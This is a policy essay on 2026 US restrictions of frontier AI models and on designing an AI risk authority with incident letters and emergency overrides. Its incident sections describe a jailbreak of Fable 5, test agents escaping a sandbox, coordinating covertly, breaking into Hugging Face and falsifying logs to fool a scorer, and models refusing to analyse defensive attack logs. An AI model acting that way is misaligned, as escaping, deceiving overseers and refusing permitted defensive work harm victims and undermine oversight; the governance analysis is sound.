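In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the world's most capable AI models. The procedure was much looser than those for overruling a central bank or objecting to a fishing quota. The government acted directly on the company, and there was no public numerical target for AI risk and no independent authority to overrule. Two weeks later OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

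### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which mainly concerns the threat such models pose to computer systems. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models qualify.

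Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

The threshold is the closest thing in the order to a target, but it measures a model's capabilities rather than the harm models cause. It is also set through a classified process, so the public cannot tell when a model has crossed it.

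Section 3 of the order includes a disclaimer that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But another clause preserves every power that government departments already have by law. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaching the disclaimer. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

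### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

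At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, took effect immediately and applied "until further notice". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

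Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter on 16 June. A Canadian finance minister who issues a directive to the central bank must publish it immediately and say how long it will last, but neither rule applied to Lutnick.

### The legal power and the scope for appeal

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

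The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he relied on. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

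Neither provision clearly applied. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. It was also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it lacked that power.

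The department could reply that access lets foreigners copy a model by distillation, which means training their own model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument because the department's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

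Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, but Commerce would decide either way. The Act exempts most of the department's export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued, arguing among other things that the controls lacked statutory authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

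Congress had no vote on the letter, but some members demanded an explanation. In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked Commerce which laws it had relied on and whether it had followed the Act's process for interagency review and public notice. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

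### The security case

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so a jailbreak that fully removed its safeguards would give that ability to anyone with an account, including foreign intelligence services. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern.

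Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told the committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. He said another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses such risks. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also maintained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

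The government had reason to move quickly. Suppose a serious jailbreak would do 50 times as much harm as suspending the model for a few days. Suspending it is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 2%. A government can reasonably believe the chance is that high before anyone has finished testing. It also has reason to keep the details secret, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers.

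This argument is strongest in the first few days. As testing continues, the government learns more about the danger and the harm from the suspension grows, so it needs better evidence to keep the model offline for a third week than it needed to suspend it on the first evening.

### The objections

Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor, already known, and discoverable with other public models. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight it tried on the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of any capability.

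These tests are good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, though they come from a company with a lot to lose. They are weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. But the government has not published its own technical assessment, so outsiders have only one side's evidence.

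Anthropic wanted Congress to pass a law letting the government block unsafe models through a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, similarly argues that the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger, and that it disrupted customers everywhere by acting after the release.

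Some critics also suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and the two were in a legal dispute. There is no direct evidence that this led to the June letter, which the government might have sent anyway. But Lutnick gave no reasons and there was no published standard, so the government could not easily rebut the suspicion.

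The restriction was also poorly matched to the risk the government described, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The nationality rule reduced the danger only because Anthropic could not enforce it selectively and had to shut the models down completely.

### How the restrictions ended

The restrictions ended through private negotiation. According to people quoted by Fortune (2026), US officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the controls once it addressed their security concerns. The officials never published what Anthropic would have to do to meet that condition.

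On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, and reserved the right to change the terms. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed offline for longer. This makes sense if the government was worried about who could use the models, since Fable 5 was open to the public.

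In a third letter, dated 30 June, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, though nothing in the first letter limited how long they could last.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. These promises may well improve security, but they went far beyond fixing one jailbreak, and Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse such requests while its main product was offline.

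### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI presented its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the controls on Anthropic. It had already shown the government what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

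OpenAI received a request, not an order, so it had nothing to appeal. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

OpenAI's concession was visible, unlike the hidden ones in Lohmann's model, because Altman said publicly what the company would otherwise have done. The threat may not have been OpenAI's only reason to concede, since the company also had an interest in shaping the rules for later releases.

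### A framework kept secret

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner could not tell which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

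The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. Detailed results could point attackers to useful techniques, and developers could train a model to pass a published test without making it safer. But the government could keep the tests secret and still disclose who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object.

Conner worries most that an administration could abuse a secret procedure. For example, it could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. He does not claim that either has happened. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly to have the power to override the decision.

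The administration has been more open about a later agreement. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed that each company would set up an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

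If a company discloses that it has hired an auditor, anyone will be able to check whether it did so by the deadline. But a company could meet every deadline while its models became more dangerous. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give the government's power over AI releases a firmer legal basis. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the main source for the table.

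| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective? | No binding federal safety standards | The government, through the conditions for approving a model | The government, through binding safety standards |
| Who must explain? | Developers, with independent bodies checking them | Developers, with independent bodies checking them | Developers, to government evaluators inside the company |
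| Who can overrule a developer? | The government, by blocking a dangerous model | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking release |
| For how long? | No time limit reported | Until the government approves the model | No time limit reported |

The explanation duties apply to companies. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty on the regulator to say publicly why it blocked a model, or why it allowed one that later caused harm. The first version of FRONTIER, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July, set out fairly detailed duties for developers, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That version also let the department suspend a model's deployment by emergency order (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced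 in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026).

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills sets a measurable limit on AI risk. SAFE comes closest to using numbers, because it would let CAISI require companies to state and respect limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Such a limit is more like a central bank's interest rate than an inflation target, because it is a way to control risk and Congress would still not have said how much risk is acceptable.

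The proposed regulator would also be part of the department that sent the June letter, under a Secretary whom the President can dismiss. An override power like Canada's or Australia's would add little, because the government would already control the decision. MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's present practice into law. Companies would get a clearer procedure but not an independent judge of the risk.

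SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the government could halt a model that summer, but most of the other measures would not take effect until December 2028.

None of the three bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Only SAFE had formal Republican support, from Maloy, because Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

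## Explanation duties and emergency overrides for a national AI risk authority

An AI risk authority would be a public expert body that chooses the rules and tests to keep AI risk within a limit that elected politicians set. Such bodies are still mostly hypothetical. Britain's AI Security Institute studies dangerous models, but it cannot compel companies to work with it and could do no more than advise them if it found a serious risk, as Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

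Published proposals contain parts of a stronger system. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a US regulator with three licence tiers, including one for training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. A proposal on Lawfare would let a self-regulatory organisation write the rules and a government agency approve them or send them back, which is a mild form of override. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) comes closer to an explanation duty. It proposes an independent body that would judge developers' answers about who controls their systems and publish its verdicts, but could not stop a developer from going ahead.

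The trigger, letter and override described below adapt central-bank rules to AI. Details and numbers without a named source are inferences from those rules, not published proposals.

### A limit that may never be visibly missed

The Bank of England knows within weeks whether it has missed its target, but an AI risk authority might never find out. Suppose a legislature told it to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000. California's law on advanced AI counts risks as catastrophic if they would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. A year without such an event is likely whether the authority is within its limit or far outside it. If the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, ten times the limit, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would still be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

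If the yearly risk is p and each year is independent, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a risk above p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 quiet years. AI systems and safeguards would also have to stay similar throughout, but AI changes within months. Ten quiet years would rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%.

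A catastrophe in the first decade would be strong evidence that the authority had missed its target, because the chance of one would be only about 1% if the risk were within the limit. But a duty to explain that begins only after a catastrophe is of little use, so the authority needs to explain itself after more frequent, less harmful events.

### Counting precursors

A precursor is a lesser event, such as a contained loss of control, that signals a raised chance of a severe one. Suppose the remit tolerates an average of two serious precursors a quarter and requires a letter after any quarter with five or more. If precursors occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution:

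P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

Here m is the average number per quarter. When m is 2, the chance of five or more in a quarter is about 5%, so the authority would have to write an unnecessary letter roughly once every five years. If the rate doubles to 4, the chance of a letter in a given quarter is still only about 37%.

| Letter due at | Chance of a letter if the average is still 2 | Chance of a letter if the average has doubled to 4 |
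|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 21% |

A letter takes little effort, so a threshold of four is defensible. Counting over a longer period helps more. If the tolerated number is eight a year and a letter is due at 14, the false-alarm rate is about 3% and the chance of catching a doubled rate is about 73%. A yearly count takes longer to reveal a problem, so the remit could use a quarterly count to catch sudden changes and a yearly count to catch slower ones.

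A single event can be serious enough to warrant an explanation. The remit could therefore also require a letter whenever an AI system gets past its containment and enters another organisation's computers without permission, even if it is the only precursor that year.

The number of precursors to tolerate would be partly a guess, because nobody knows how often a precursor in AI would turn into a catastrophe. Tolerating eight a year is consistent with an annual catastrophe limit of 1 in 1,000 only if fewer than one precursor in 8,000 would turn into a catastrophe. A rise in the count is better evidence that risk has grown than the count is of the size of the risk.

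### Missing and manipulated reports

The count also depends on what companies notice and report. Suppose the number of precursors doubles from two to four a quarter, while companies go from reporting all of them to reporting half. The authority still counts two on average, and the chance of a letter stays at 5%. Better monitoring raises the count even when the danger has not changed. To distinguish changes in danger from changes in reporting, the authority could stage harmless containment failures at random and see what share the companies report.

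Incidents reported late can also leave a quarterly count too low. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September 2026 tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software themselves) hijacked a German website. A count for April to June would have missed that incident and needed correcting months later. The remit should require a letter whenever a correction pushes an earlier quarter over the threshold.

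Companies and regulators could also argue over what counts as serious. When California sued OpenAI in November over a different incident, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called that incident one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). At two a quarter, 80 incidents would take ten years to accumulate. Letters would become routine under a broad definition and might become very rare under a narrow one. A company could also report several failures as one incident. If a single flaw causes incidents at several companies, those incidents are not independent, and the Poisson formula will understate the chance of a false alarm.

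If the authority did the counting, it would have a reason to keep the count low. New Zealand's Reserve Bank was in a similar position when it calculated the inflation measure its board used to judge the Governor. A national audit office could do the counting instead. Having a separate body do it would matter even more if the authority's head could be dismissed over the count, as a New Zealand Governor could be for missing the inflation target.

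Heavy fines for precursors would probably make companies report fewer of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that governance can at best reduce risk, so stringent penalties for isolated failures are hard to justify. It also cites the UK data-protection regulator's policy of considering self-reporting when deciding how to respond. An AI risk authority could follow that policy and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment.

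### What the letter should contain

The authority can't explain an incident it hasn't heard about, so companies would have to report incidents to it first. California already requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model (text of the law on Counsel Stack). Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this is too little to answer the most important questions, such as how the company detected the incident and whether it had seen similar ones.

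One proposal is to send a simple notice first and a fuller report later when reporting quickly would interfere with containing the incident. An AI risk authority could make this two-step process the normal procedure. A company would have 24 hours to send a short notice after discovering that an AI system had got around its controls, and 15 days to send a fuller report.

The head of the authority would sign the open letter and address it to the minister who sets the risk limit. The authority would publish it the same day and send a copy to a committee of the legislature. After a single severe event, the authority would have to send a first letter within seven days of learning of the event and a full letter within 45 days. If the quarterly count triggered the duty, it would have to send only one letter, within 30 days of the end of the quarter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges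 that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

The full letter should set out:

- what happened and which trigger it met
- what the company and the authority knew beforehand, and why the existing rules did not prevent it
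- what the authority has changed, or why it has changed nothing
- when it expects precursors to return to the tolerated rate
- what stricter rules would cost in delayed research or lost benefits, and why it chose this balance
- its estimate of the current risk, as a range, with any disagreement among its experts

The Bank of England's letters are vaguest about the date and the trade-off. To prevent the same vagueness, a legislature could borrow a checklist from *Who Can Say No?*, which would check developers' answers for a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has exercised or independently tested. If the stop had been neither exercised nor tested, the developer could say so instead. The authority's letter would similarly name the official who can halt a dangerous test and say when anyone last checked that the halt works.

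The minister would reply within 28 days, after the legislative committee had questioned the authority's head, rather than on the same day, as happens in Britain.

### The confidential annex

The authority would use a confidential annex for details that would help attackers, such as a working method of breaking into an unpatched system. A small legislative committee with security-cleared technical staff could read the whole annex.

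California has a weaker version of this arrangement. The public can't obtain companies' incident reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators and the governor, but sometimes without information that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Under the design proposed here, the authority would decide what to withhold from the public, and companies could not remove anything from the committee's copy.

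The public would still need to know whether the missing details matter. When METR investigated OpenAI in August 2026, OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. The committee's chair could sign a similar statement for each letter. The authority should also publish the technical details once companies have fixed the flaws, because other companies may learn from them.

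### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The incident METR investigated shows how these rules might have worked. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents found ways out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

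The table compares the main events, from the technical report by OpenAI, with what the proposed rules would have required.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the proposed rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees some of the disallowed access | Notice from OpenAI by about 27 May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Notice by 28 June, if staff recognise the breach |
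| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service | Notice by 6 July |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None yet, because OpenAI does not know |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible | Notice by 21 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | First letter from the authority by 28 July, full letter by 4 September |

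The quarterly count would probably not have triggered a letter before the attack. Even if the authority had counted the May internet access, the hijacked German website and the June takeover of the software service separately, OpenAI would have added only three precursors to the second-quarter count. The German incident also became known too late to help. The rule about entering another organisation's computers would have required a letter, but only after the damage was done.

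The early notices were the main chance to prevent the attack. A notice in late May would have reached the authority more than six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI might not have sent one. It reports that even in early July, the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A reporting duty does little if the people who see the evidence don't recognise it. Staff can recognise "an agent reached the internet when it had no permission" more easily than "a loss of control". OpenAI is now developing its own triggers for escalating such events, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

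By 5 July OpenAI's staff knew the software service was seriously compromised. A 24-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to notify the authority by 6 July, the day before the tests resumed. A 72-hour deadline would have allowed it to wait until 8 July, after agents had regained internet access. Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including this one, may allow more relaxed reporting. That is reasonable for the full report but not for the first notice.

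The authority could then have asked OpenAI to keep the tests stopped until it understood what the agents had done. It might instead have accepted OpenAI's repairs, which removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable routes. Agents found another way out within about a day of the restart, so early notice would have helped only if the authority had been more cautious than OpenAI.

California's law did not require a report of the hack. At a hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

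METR's evidence shows how hard that fourth category is to apply. At least 20% of the agents it studied expressed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. But in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that was deception against OpenAI. METR also published this evidence over a month after OpenAI discovered its role. A trigger based on unauthorised entry would not have required a judgement about deception. OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

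### What the two letters could have said

A first letter on 28 July could have confirmed that agents being tested had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. It could also have said that OpenAI had stopped the tests and, on 25 July, had halted all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. Even the dates of the attack would have been useful, because three days after OpenAI's announcement neither company had disclosed exactly when it took place, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

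The letter should have described the motive tentatively, because a confident explanation in the first week would probably have been wrong. In July many people thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

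By 4 September the authority could have drawn on the reports that METR and OpenAI published on 26 August. The full letter could have described the missed warnings and explained that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting their environment. It could also have reported that OpenAI took a week to discover the attack, which Forlini (2026) treats as a central finding in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

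The authority would still have needed its own investigators. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans to prevent another, and almost all the records METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers had influenced some of its edits, though it stood by its conclusions. An authority with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on an invitation. Without such a right, US officials had to ask OpenAI for an explanation, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that it had joined a coalition of 15 states seeking one.

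Estimating the remaining risk would have been the hardest part. One of the investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Arnold and Llerena noted that it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which put it short of the mass harm that California's law describes. Both views fit the facts, so an honest letter would have given a wide range of estimates.

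### Orders that tighten and orders that loosen

The authority could pause a test or block a release under its own rules, so the government would need an override only if it thought the authority was too lax or too strict. In Britain, Canada and Australia, the same override procedure applies whether a minister wants higher or lower interest rates. For AI, the law should make it easier for the government to tighten the rules than to loosen them.

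If a government wrongly lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. A mistaken interest-rate cut also does lasting damage, but the central bank can raise the rate again. A government can likewise lift a mistaken pause a week later, although some of the lost time may matter.

A mistaken decision to loosen AI safety rules would usually look like a success. Suppose it raised the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for three months. The chance of a catastrophe during those months would be about 0.25%, so voters would almost certainly see new products and no catastrophe. By contrast, a minister who cuts interest rates before an election has to expect inflation later.

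| | Order to tighten | Order to loosen |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | Immediately | After the legislature approves it |
| What the government publishes first | The order and its reasons | The order, its reasons and the authority's risk estimate |
| Legislative vote | Within 28 days, or the order lapses | Before the order starts |
| Sunset | Three months after it starts | Three months after it starts |
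| Renewal | Only after another vote | Only after another vote and a new risk estimate |

A sunset ends a measure automatically on a set date. The 28 days would include recesses, unlike those in Britain's section 19, so a government could not avoid a vote by acting in summer. Every order would have to be specific, as in Canada, and the legislature would receive the expert body's objections, as in Australia. Each order would apply to every model that posed the same risk, which would make it harder to target one company.

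A sunset clause gives little protection if a company can do something irreversible while the looser rule is in force. A loosening order should therefore not cover the publication of model weights that the authority considers dangerous. A government that wanted to allow publication would have to pass an ordinary law.

### How fast an override would have to work

In July, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The whole episode lasted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, to 13 July, when the attack ended. If a government order tightening the rules had first needed legislative approval, and the legislature had taken 28 days, the order would have come into force in early August.

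An order that takes effect immediately, as in Britain, avoids this delay. But it could not have stopped the attack while it was under way, because neither the government nor OpenAI knew about it. The government could have made a difference on 6 July if OpenAI had reported the earlier compromise and the authority had wanted to let the tests resume. After 20 July, OpenAI shut down the tests itself, so an override would probably have added little.

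An attack that takes 13 hours calls for automatic controls set up in advance. The authority could require companies to use monitoring software that halts a test as soon as an agent reaches the internet without permission. An override would be useful over days or weeks, when the danger is known and the government disagrees with the authority about what to do.

### Political abuse, excess caution and lost competitiveness

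A government could use a power to tighten rules immediately against a company it dislikes. The US government kept Anthropic's most capable models from the public for 18 days in June 2026, and a power that lasts 28 days without a vote would allow a longer shutdown. Requiring the government to publish its reasons and apply the rules to all companies would make abuse harder to hide, but a court should also be able to hear an urgent challenge within days. A 14-day limit would reduce the harm further but give legislators less time to examine technical evidence.

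These safeguards would be less effective in a country whose leader can dismiss the authority's head at will. The Lawfare proposal notes that the US president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies, so it relies on the self-regulatory organisation's nonprofit board for independence. But reducing political control in this way could give companies more influence, because industry would probably pay for such a body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this kind of funding raises concerns about incentives.

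As in Lohmann's model, an expert body may give way in advance if it expects the government to overrule it. Requiring a minister to win a vote before any loosening would also protect the authority by making that threat weaker.

The authority could also be too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster but might never notice a medicine or security tool that arrived late. Requiring it to explain long delays in approving models would help, much as the Governor of the Bank of England must explain inflation that is too low as well as too high.

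Hugging Face's response to the attack shows that caution can be dangerous. It asked two Anthropic models to analyse the attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). If a government rule had caused the refusals, a company under attack could not have waited for a legislature to vote. The authority should be able to give named defenders access itself and withdraw it afterwards. Whether a decision can be reversed matters more than whether it loosens a rule, although the two often go together.

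Strict national rules could also send customers to foreign competitors. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 held top benchmark positions among accessible models while Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline. Users therefore had an alternative, though this doesn't show that American companies lost them permanently. A three-month restriction on a whole class of models would do these companies more harm, and it could increase the danger if users moved to foreign models with weaker safeguards.

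The objection is weaker when an order restricts an internal test. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so stopping its tests on 6 July would have delayed some of OpenAI's research but taken no product away from customers. Immediate tightening is easiest to justify in cases like this. For a model already in wide use, the government should have to show why a narrower restriction would not work.

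## An AI risk authority shared by treaty parties

An AI risk authority shared by treaty parties would answer to many governments, so the treaty has to settle who receives its explanation when it misses a target, who judges that explanation and whose votes can reverse its decisions. A national authority would explain itself to one minister, and one legislature could approve or reject an order overruling it. No shared authority exists. International proposals to control the computing power behind AI are still conceptual or in early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the evidence comes from draft texts.

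Most of these drafts limit training, the process that creates an AI model, by the number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A training limit is an instrument rather than a target. A treaty, like a national authority, could use a count of precursors to trigger an explanation, but the drafts mostly concern who may change the limit.

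### Three draft treaties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the same danger, is similar but gives states other than these two more power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a shorter draft.

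All three would start by banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states oversee the limit? | The US and China, by consensus | A council of 15 states, by majority | All parties, at a yearly conference |
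| What may the technical body do alone? | Change the limit for 30 days in an emergency, or pause training | The same | A future agency would adjust the limit |
| How can states reverse an emergency change? | Either the US or China withholds approval after 30 days | The council fails to approve it by majority after 30 days | No procedure given |
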